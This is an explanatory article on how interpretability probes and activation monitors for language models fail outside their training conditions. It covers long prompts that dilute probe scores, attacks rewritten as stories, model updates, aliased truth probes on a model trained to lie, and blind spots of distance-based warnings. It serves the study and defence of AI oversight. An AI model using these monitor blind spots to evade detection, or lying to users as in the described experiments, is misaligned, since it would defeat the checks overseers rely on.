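# How interpretability tools can detect that they are being used outside their validity range

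## What a validity range is, and what a tool would need to notice leaving it

Interpretability tools are methods for working out what a neural network computes internally. Developers of language models have begun to use them for oversight, where a tool examines the model's internal state while the model works, and a person or another program acts on the result. The makers of such a tool fit it to one version of one model using a collection of texts, then measure its accuracy on more texts of the same sort. The tool will return an answer on any other text and, usually, on any later version of the model, but the answer looks the same whether or not the measured accuracy still holds. Researchers have therefore been looking for signals that can be computed while the tool runs and could warn users when it is no longer as accurate as measured.

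### The tools, and one example

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each of its layers, a long vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are its activations. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that takes activations as input and outputs a score for one property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the simplest version as an average over the text:

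score = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations of the n tokens, and w is a list of weights fixed in training. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or acts in some other way. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little to the cost of running it, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double that cost. Google DeepMind now uses more elaborate probes of this kind to catch misuse of its Gemini models.

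A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name. A causal explanation is an account of which internal parts of the model produce a given behaviour. A monitor is any system that scores a model's inputs, outputs or activations to flag trouble. It can be a probe or a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe.

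Suppose a company trains a probe on short English chats to flag dangerous requests, tests it on more short English chats, and deploys it. A year later the same model works as an agent. It runs commands, opens files and fetches web pages, and the record of one task can run to 20,000 tokens, most of them machine output. The company applies the old probe to these records. The formula above already suggests one way for this to go wrong: a dangerous passage of 50 tokens makes up half of a 100-token chat but only one part in 400 of the tool record, so the harmless remainder all but fixes the average. (Kramár and colleagues did find the move from short to long inputs hard for existing probes.)

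### Recall, false alarms, ranking and confidence

Say the company's original test had 1,000 chats, 20 of them dangerous and 980 harmless. At the chosen threshold, the probe flagged 15 of the dangerous chats and 49 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of dangerous chats it flagged, was 15/20, or 75%. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless chats it flagged, was 49/980, or 5%. Only 15 of the 64 flags were correct, which is normal when dangerous chats are rare.

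AUROC measures how well the scores rank inputs, regardless of the threshold. Pairing each dangerous chat with each harmless one gives 19,600 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction in which the dangerous chat has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If the count is 18,032, the AUROC is 0.92. A score with no information gets 0.5. Some tools also output probabilities, which are calibrated if they match frequencies. For example, about eight of ten chats that each get a probability of 0.8 should turn out to be dangerous.

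A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance to limit false alarms to 5%.

### The validity range

The validity range of a tool is the set of inputs and model versions on which its answers meet a stated standard of accuracy. The range depends on the standard, so the standard has to be set first. For example, short English chats may be inside the probe's range if the company asks for 70% recall at a 5% false alarm rate, but outside it if the company asks for 90% recall. Such a standard applies to a kind of input, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

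A probe's validity range also depends on what the company counts as one case. Gao calculates that if a probe raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps, and the steps are independent, an agent's harmless ten-step task will set off at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 steps, the probability is 64%. So the company could leave the probe's validity range just by going from single chats to whole tasks, even if the probe remained as accurate on each step.

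The definition of a validity range should include the model version, because a probe's weights refer to one network's internal coordinates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, swapped the underlying model for a later public release, and reran the same prompts. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, recall instead fell from 0.738 to 0.365, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so an update that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change it, even though that shift moves prompts across a fixed threshold.

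The false alarm rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of the 18 comparisons. Eight of those 11 were in a first batch, where most of the updates turned a raw base model into a chat model, a bigger change than the usual upgrade. The other three were among the nine comparisons in a second batch, where most of the updates were to models that were already instruction-tuned.

Fine-tuning can damage the ranking too. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, compared with about 2% after quantisation (storing the model's numbers at lower precision). Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered nearly all of the loss, so the information was still there, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used.

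### Two kinds of change, one of them invisible without labels

Let X be the tool's input, here an activation, and Y the correct output, here whether the request is dangerous. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), how often each input occurs, while P(Y|X), the chance that a given activation comes from a dangerous request, stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) itself. The literature on data streams uses other names. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, calls a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift".

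If the company's customers start pasting in server logs, that is covariate shift, at least at first. For an example of concept shift, suppose 100 requests a day produce activations of a type the probe scores as harmless, and one of them is dangerous. Attackers learn that this phrasing gets through, and some months later 20 of the 100 are dangerous. Ordinary users happen to send fewer requests of that type, so the daily total is still 100. The activations are distributed as before, but the probe now misses 20 dangerous requests a day instead of one. A policy change can have the same effect without any attacker. Shire and Kim left successive releases of the guard model Llama Guard out of their main comparisons because the list of hazards had changed between releases, so the same text could call for a different label.

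A test on unlabelled activations can detect the server logs by comparing the new activations with the old ones, but it cannot detect the attackers. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that any statistic computed from activations alone is a function of X, so if P(X) has not changed, the distribution of that statistic has not changed either, whatever has happened to P(Y|X). A test designed to fire by mistake in 5% of weeks will therefore still fire in 5% of weeks after the concept shift. More sophisticated scores do not help, because *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that, under pure concept shift, no way of aggregating input-based error predictions beats chance.

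Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even a user who knows everything about the old labelled data and everything about the new inputs except their labels can't determine the tool's accuracy on the new data without assumptions strong enough to fix P(Y|X) there. In their example, the inputs form two overlapping clusters, one for each label, and the clusters' relative sizes change. P(Y|X) may have stayed the same, or the mix of labels may have changed while the inputs for each label kept the same distribution. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly but imply different error rates, so a method that is right under one is wrong under the other.

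In practice the two shifts often occur together. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, injected artificial changes into a set of about 590,000 online transactions, some of them fraudulent. Label-free monitoring caught covariate shift in every time window, both alone and mixed with concept shift, but missed concept shift when the inputs were unchanged. He held the inputs fixed by design, so the miss confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often such cases occur. A model update also mixes the two, because the same text now yields a different activation and the same activation may stand for something else. The company's move from chats to tool records changes the inputs so much that almost any test would raise an alarm, but the alarm wouldn't show whether the probe's accuracy had dropped.

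### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the data used to build the tool, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The tool can be right or wrong about either kind of input, which gives four cases.

| | The probe is right | The probe is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A short English chat about a pasta recipe gets a low score | A short English request for a dangerous procedure, worded like homework, gets a low score |
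| Unfamiliar input | A long tool record in which the agent writes malware gets a high score | A long tool record with one dangerous command among thousands of harmless lines gets a low score |

Engineers who build runtime monitors for safety-critical systems, such as aircraft that land by camera, have already faced this problem. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. Retraining a network changes its scope, whereas whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the task and the training data. They argue that a monitor's job is to reject inputs outside the model's scope, and that OOD detection is a proxy that fails in two ways.

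A monitor can fail by rejecting correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs by a factor of two, their image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that treats the brightened photographs as out-of-distribution and rejects them all discards four correct answers for every wrong one.

The other failure, which is worse for safety, is when the tool is wrong on a familiar input. The homework-style request gets a low score because its activations resemble those of harmless training chats, and that resemblance also keeps any measure of unfamiliarity low. A threshold low enough to catch the request would also reject similar harmless chats. Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of every image. They mixed ordinary test images with images of objects the classifier had no category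 for, and in most of these experiments the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. That figure probably understates the problem, because the classifier is bound to be wrong on every novel object and the perfect detector catches all of those errors. With fewer novel objects, the share of errors missed would be larger. One of their networks even misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on.

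### The four parts of a warning system

Most methods for warning that a tool has left its validity range have the same four parts. The first is a reference sample, the stored activations or scores that define what counts as familiar. The second is a validity score, a number computed at run time that is meant to rise as the tool leaves its range. The third is a threshold on that score, and the fourth is an action to take when the score passes it. The company might store the activations of 5,000 test chats, compute how far each new record lies from their mean, and set the threshold at the distance that only 1% of fresh chats exceed. Beyond that distance the probe abstains, or gives no verdict, and a person reads the record.

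The 1% fixes how often familiar inputs will set off the warning, but not what share of the probe's errors the warning will catch. The company needs labelled errors to measure that share. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that common methods equate high uncertainty, or a large distance between internal features, with being out-of-distribution, though neither is the same thing. So a high score is imperfect evidence that the input is unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity is imperfect evidence that the tool is wrong.

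Recall, false alarm rate and AUROC apply to the warning as well as to the tool, and it is easy to mix up what they count. The warning's recall can mean the share of the tool's wrong answers that trigger it, but many papers instead report the share of unfamiliar inputs that trigger it. A score could separate tool records from chats with an AUROC of 0.99 but separate wrong verdicts from right ones no better than chance.

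In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for a network that looks for the runway in images of a landing approach. The network erred on 20% of 2,212 test images. One monitor rejected any image whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training images. By their figures, it rejected 19% of the images, and the network had erred on about 21% of those, so rejecting images at random would have done nearly as well. A second monitor stored the network's internal features from correct detections and rejected detections whose features fell outside the range of those stored features. About 38% of its rejections were errors. On images with light random noise, the network erred 32% of the time. The brightness-and-edges monitor caught all of those errors but rejected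 nearly every image, while the internal-feature monitor caught about one error in eight.

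## How probes fail outside their training data

A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability with the formula

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and that in the training data the dangerous chats lay near (2, 0) and the harmless ones near (−2, 0). Training might then produce w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so that a typical dangerous chat gets σ(2) = 0.88.

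An activation at (8, 0) resembles nothing in the training data, but the probe gives it σ(8) = 0.9997, a higher confidence than on the chats it was built for. The score depends on how far h lies from the boundary where p = 0.5, and no term in the formula lowers the confidence when h is far from the training data.

An activation at (2, 30) is also far from anything in training, and it gets 0.88 again, because w·h = 1×2 + 0×30 = 2. Moving at right angles to w never changes the score. In a real model such as Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, activations have 3,584 coordinates, so a linear probe reads one direction and the other 3,583 have no effect on its score. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) measured a similar effect for probes that read 64 directions. Between 96% and 98% of the squared average difference between missed harmful prompts and harmless ones lay outside those directions,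 compared with 87–91% for the harmful prompts in training.

A warning therefore has to come from something other than the probability, such as how far h lies from the training activations.

### Short prompts and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the clearest measurement from a production setting. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also used short prompts to choose each probe's threshold, with a heavy penalty for false alarms. They then made long attack prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories. The matching harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

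| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average with learned weights (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring token for each of 20 sets of weights | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
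| Attention, with long prompts added to training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The averaging probe almost stopped raising alarms, flagging only 0.5% of the harmless long prompts and 0.9% of the attacks. Someone watching only the number of alarms could have missed the failure. A probe that uses the highest-scoring token instead raises too many false alarms on long prompts, because more tokens mean more chances for one to score high by accident.

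Google DeepMind chose the ten-token windows for its later experiments. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Neither change made the probes robust in general. The ten-token probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

A simple token count would have shown that these prompts differed in length from the training data, but most changes are harder to detect.

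### Truth directions and new tasks

Many researchers have trained probes to read whether a statement is true, or whether a model's answer is correct, hoping that one direction would work for every subject. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a probe on each of seven datasets to predict whether Qwen 2.5 7B had answered correctly, then trying each probe on the other six. Probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed when moved to or from biology or mathematics.

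The title of Azizian and colleagues' paper overstates its measurements. They compared the probes' weights by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, and called a pair nearly orthogonal if its cosine was below 0.5, which only requires an angle of more than 60°. The cosine also accounts for just 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe loses on a new task. The finding that probes fail on new tasks is still well supported. Neither training on the six other tasks together nor replacing the linear probe with a network of 16 specialised probes closed the gap.

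Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested the same kind of probe more systematically. They trained over 2,000 probes on two models and moved the training data away from the test data in stages. Their score is 1 if the probe ranks answers by reliability as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, their best simple probe scored:

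- 0.63 when they trained it on the same dataset,
- 0.46 when they trained it on a mixture of other datasets, some for the same task,
- 0.26 when they trained it on one other dataset for the same task,
- 0.35 when they trained it on several datasets for a different task, and 0.32 with only one.

The probability that Llama assigned to its own answer, which requires no probe, scored 0.57. On long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. Part of that drop depends on how correctness is measured, since the probe scored up to 0.14 when a language model judged the answers.

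Ordinary validation gave little help in choosing a probe that would transfer. On familiar data, a probe on Llama's middle layer scored 0.63 and one on its top layer scored 0.54, a seemingly modest difference. When trained on different tasks from those used for testing, the middle-layer probe scored 0.35 and the top-layer probe scored −0.14, which is worse than chance.

Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes trained separately on each dataset still worked. So the activations still contain the information, but its relation to correctness appears to change between datasets. One possible explanation is concept shift, meaning that the chance of a correct answer at a given activation has changed. Another is that the datasets produce different activations, and the old probe is extending a straight boundary into a region where it had no training data. Azizian and colleagues plotted activations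 from different tasks and found that most tasks formed separate clusters, which fits the second explanation. The difference matters for warnings because a measure of distance could detect a new cluster but not pure concept shift.

Probes can also fail when their training text was produced differently from the text they monitor. Real examples of a model deceiving someone are rare, so researchers often train probes on off-policy responses, meaning text that the monitored model did not produce in the ordinary way. Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) compared such training data across eight behaviours in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. The loss in performance varied by behaviour, and changing the subject domain reduced performance more than using off-policy text did. They expect probes for deception and deliberate underperformance to be among those that transfer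 badly to real use.

### Evidence that probes can transfer

Other probes have done much better outside their training data. Probes trained on synthetic data to detect high-stakes conversations reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real data, according to a talk at the Actionable Interpretability workshop. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B, when restricted to a few of the main directions of variation in its training activations, did nearly as well on three new datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

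Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile the two sets of findings. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics), and each probe transferred well to the other four. But the probes failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on every domain did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new one, which isolated some directions that work in every domain and others that work in only one.

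A probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that a general direction is missing, since training on one domain can produce a blend of general and domain-specific directions. This helps a company that can collect labelled examples from every domain it cares about, but it helps less with kinds of lies that nobody has thought to include in the training data.

Ying and colleagues can also predict which transfers will work. Instead of the ordinary cosine between two probes' weights, they use

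cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the new domain, which records how much they vary in each direction. This quantity is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. For example, let w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1), which are at right angles. If the first coordinate has variance 100, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. The probes give almost the same scores, because the coordinate they disagree about barely varies. Low ordinary cosines like those of Azizian and colleagues are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

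Across pairs of real datasets, the weighted cosine predicted the AUROC after transfer with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In simulations, the weighted cosine's R² was always at least 0.95.

This method can help explain a probe's failure afterwards, but it can't serve as a live warning. Computing Σ takes only unlabelled activations, but training w₂, the probe for the new domain, requires labels from that domain. Anyone who has those labels can measure the old probe's accuracy directly. The high R² is also less surprising than it looks, because if w₂ is almost perfect in the new domain, an old probe whose scores correlate strongly with w₂'s will usually rank the inputs well too.

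### Two properties that coincide in training

A probe can also fail because its training data doesn't distinguish the property it was meant to read from another one. If two properties have the same label on every training example, a probe fitted to one is also fitted to the other. This is called aliasing, and it can cause errors only on inputs where the two properties differ.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) isolates the problem with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either one.

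Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, until it lied on every rival trial. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, which is almost perfectly backwards. As a detector of the required answer, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994. The two must add up to 1, because with rivals the required answer is always the opposite of the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the bit was still there to be read. (That second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt.)

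Jayabahu fitted two probes for Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of the instructions. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A user could not have known from accuracy on ally trials which probe to trust. Probes trained on ally trials do not always make reversed predictions on rival trials. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

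Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a similar failure with ordinary facts. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe then scored false answers as more factual than true ones. It may have been tracking which answer the model was expected to give.

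They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to separate the two properties, and replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The improved probe still flipped, but only on questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. Its scores on basic science questions stayed roughly the same. The true answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute, but the same thing happened in a conversation about chakras, where the facts are less ambiguous. Separating the two properties in training therefore did not protect the probe from the next change of context, and a user who checked it mid-conversation with simple factual questions would have concluded that it was working.

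If true and false answers swap places along w, the overall distribution of scores can stay much the same, so a histogram of the scores might not show the problem.

### Less information in the input

A probe's score may fall even if the probe reads the model as well as before. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, studied small transformers that estimate an effect by combining the results of several studies. To weight the studies properly, the model must infer how much the true effect varies between them. Garg probed for the total weight, then changed the data so that the results varied mostly because of random error within each study instead of real variation between studies. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40.

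Garg compares each score with two reference points. The floor is the R² that one could get from the studies' reported error variances alone, and the ceiling is the best possible R² from the full input. The floor went from 0.01 to 0.09, but the ceiling dropped from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the available range that the probe recovered was

before: (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78
after: (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

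so the representation had not become less informative relative to what the data allowed. The model's own prediction error meanwhile rose by a factor of 12 to 15. Much of that came from harder data, but not all of it. The error had been within 3% of what an ideal estimator could achieve, and afterwards it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal. The model really had got worse at its task, while the quantity inside it remained about as readable as before.

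If a user had required an R² of 0.6, the probe would still have left its validity range. The distinction affects what to do next, because retraining cannot get a probe past the ceiling. Finding the ceiling requires either labelled data or knowledge of how the data arose, so this is also hard to do while the tool is running.

### A new model under an old probe

Duan found that fine-tuning often damages a fixed probe's ranking but quantisation rarely does. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast after training models to refuse harmful requests.

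How much an update damages a probe depends heavily on what the probe detects. Across Duan's updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 of AUROC in 57% of cases. Probes that separate unsafe prompts from similar safe ones lost that much in only 8% of cases, and they stayed comparatively stable even when the update trained the model's refusals. Changing a behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily damage the probe associated with it. Realigning the updated model's activations without labels repaired all 111 damaged cases in Duan's repair test. The updates apparently shifted the activations regularly enough for the shift to be reversed, which is more hopeful than the raw failure rates suggest.

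Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a model's embeddings (the last token's activation, scaled to length 1), then perturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update. A perturbation of σ = 0.02, which they describe as a rotation of about 1°, reduced the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50.

That description is wrong for Sahoo and colleagues' main experiment. They add independent noise with standard deviation 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, for a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. This noise rotates an embedding of length 1 by about 31°. They also report near-chance results after adding the same vector to every embedding, which is hard to reconcile with their formula, since a constant shift should leave a linear classifier's ranking almost intact. Duan's real fine-tuning updates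 had a median loss of only 0.04 to 0.06. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. Their results are poor evidence of how much damage an update does.

In Sahoo and colleagues' experiment, 72% of the classifier's errors at the point of collapse had a confidence above 0.8. Random noise often flips the sign of w·h but doesn't systematically shrink its magnitude, so the probabilities stay extreme. Mean confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73, a drop of more than 20 standard errors over the 2,000 test comments. Sahoo and colleagues doubt that this would alert anyone, but a company that had recorded the old average could have noticed it, even though the confidence on any single comment was useless as a warning.

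### Which failures move the activations

In these cases the activations move, so a warning computed from them has something to detect:

- **Longer prompts or a new task.** The move can be large, but its size doesn't settle whether the probe still works.
- **Movement at right angles to w.** The full activation changes and the probe's score does not, so a check on scores alone will miss it.
- **Movement far out along w.** The score changes, but in the direction of greater confidence.
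- **Aliased properties coming apart.** Jayabahu's ally and rival prompts differ by one word, so the activations may move very little compared with normal variation.
- **Less informative inputs.** The activations change along with the data, but they do not reveal whether a better probe would help.
- **A model update.** The same text produces new activations, which a company can check by running stored prompts through both versions.

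In these cases they need not move at all:

- **Pure concept shift**, whether it comes from a new policy or from attackers who send familiar kinds of request.
- **Errors the probe already made on familiar inputs.** They become more costly if people begin to rely on the probe for higher stakes.

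## Distance from the training activations as a warning

The distance between a new activation and the training activations can reveal changes that a probe's score misses. Distance needs a careful definition because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a gap that is normal in one direction can be very unusual in another.

### The Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of how much the training data vary along it. The company with the chat probe could compute it as follows:

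1. Run several thousand ordinary chats through the model and store one activation per chat, from the layer that the probe reads.
2. Compute the mean μ of these activations and their covariance matrix Σ.
3. For each new activation h, compute D² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).
4. Give a warning if D exceeds a threshold, such as the distance that only 1% of fresh ordinary chats exceed.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, with μ = (0, 0) and Σ = diag(4, 0.25), so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. For the point (4, 0), D² = 4²/4 = 4 and D = 2. For the point (0, 2), D² = 2²/0.25 = 16 and D = 4. In ordinary distance, (0, 2) is half as far from the mean as (4, 0), but it is much more unusual. If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 13.5% of ordinary chats lie beyond D = 2 and 0.03% lie beyond D = 4. The 1% threshold falls at D = 3.03, so (0, 2) triggers a warning and (4,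 0) does not.

The calculation works the same way in any number of dimensions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write D² as a sum over principal components. These are perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the training data vary most, then the one with the most remaining variance, and so on:

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

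Here yᵢ is how far h lies from the mean along component i, and λᵢ is the variance of the training data along that component. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out that dividing by λᵢ gives the largest weights to the directions in which the training data vary least.

### Clusters, neighbours and residuals

A single mean and covariance describe activations well when they form one roughly elliptical cloud, but a probe's training data often form at least two. In the earlier two-coordinate example, dangerous chats lay near (2, 0) and harmless ones near (−2, 0). Suppose these are two equally large groups, each with a variance of 0.25 in both coordinates. The overall mean is then (0, 0), and the overall variance of the first coordinate is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. An activation at (0, 0) gets D = 0, the smallest possible distance, although almost no training chats lie near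 it.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this by measuring the distance to the nearest class mean:

D²_class = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c)

μ_c is the mean of class c, and Σ is now the covariance around the class means. The formula assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi consider the shared covariance implausible for a trained classifier. They also found that using separate class means added little in practice. When they used the activations of an image classifier trained on everyday objects to detect photographs of house numbers, a single mean gave the same AUROC as the class means, 0.939.

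*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied the class version to a small guard model built on the language model GPT-2, with one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. The method flagged 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks (harmful prompts disguised to get past a guard), and 96.8% of its flags were correct. These figures imply false alarms on about 3.5% of the 954 ordinary prompts. The threshold was the 99th percentile of distances among the guard's training prompts, which should have given a false alarm rate of 1%. Yang and colleagues had also trained the guard on 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar input, so their result is weak evidence about kinds of input nobody has anticipated.

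Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every activation to length 1 and measure the distance to the k-th closest stored activation:

r_k(h) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = h/‖h‖

The nearest-neighbour method used k = 50 for a classifier with ten classes and k = 200 for one with a hundred. It assumes only that unfamiliar inputs land where stored activations are sparse, but it requires keeping those activations and searching them for every input. A statistical test confirmed that the features in the paper's classifier were not Gaussian. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, nearest-neighbour distance let through 29% of unfamiliar images on average, and the Mahalanobis score let through 38%. The Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five sets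 of unfamiliar images, but it let through 68% and 84% of the images in the other two.

Sun and colleagues consider scaling activations to length 1 important to their method's success, but it also discards their original lengths. The activation at (8, 0), where the example probe was overconfident, and a typical dangerous chat at (2, 0) both become (1, 0). Nearest-neighbour distance would therefore not flag (8, 0) as unusual.

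Another approach assumes that familiar activations lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the full space. The score is the length of whatever lies outside it, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, call the residual:

R(h) = ‖(h − μ) − PPᵀ(h − μ)‖

The columns of P are the main principal components. Wang and colleagues measure from a slightly different origin, which suits their classifier. The user chooses how many components to keep. *In or Out?* (2023) follows Wang and colleagues' advice and keeps 1,000 when activations have 2,048 or more coordinates. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is a similar but non-linear score.

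The residual does not respond to anything unusual within the subspace, and it contains no information about classes. Wang and colleagues attribute the residual's weaker results on photographs of plants, where the differences between classes are subtle, to the missing class information. Their method, which combines the residual with the classifier's outputs, reached an average AUROC of 0.909 on four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method.

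In the two-cluster example, with P keeping only the first coordinate, the scores are:

| Activation | D from the overall mean | D from the nearest class mean | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), a typical dangerous chat | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0), between the clusters | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (8, 0), far out along w | 3.9 | 12 | 0 |
| (2, 30), far out at right angles to w | 60 | 60 | 30 |

The distance to the nearest class mean is large for all three unusual points. It would look less impressive with thousands of coordinates.

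### Dilution in high dimensions

For Gaussian activations, each term in the sum for D² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models, D² therefore has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.

Suppose a new kind of attack shifts activations by five standard deviations along one direction. A test of that direction alone, with a 1% false alarm rate, would catch about 99% of these attacks. But the shift adds only 5² = 25 to the full Mahalanobis score, D², which is less than a third of that score's normal standard deviation. At the same false alarm rate, D² would catch about 2% of the attacks, and its AUROC would be about 0.58.

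The effect depends on the shift being confined to a few directions. A shift of half a standard deviation along every direction adds 4,096 × 0.25 = 1,024 to D², which is more than 11 standard deviations of D² itself. The score should therefore be good at detecting a move from chats to tool records, which probably changes many directions at once. It may be poor at separating Jayabahu's ally and rival prompts, which differ by a single word.

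Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016), in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, prove a general version of this. If outliers differ from normal points only in a fixed number of directions, the expected gap between their D² values does not depend on the number of dimensions d, while the standard deviation of the gap grows as 2√d. This implies that, as d grows, an outlier's chance of having a larger D² than a normal point falls towards one half, which is no better than guessing. Archimbaud and colleagues instead conclude that the chance falls towards zero, which does not follow from their result.

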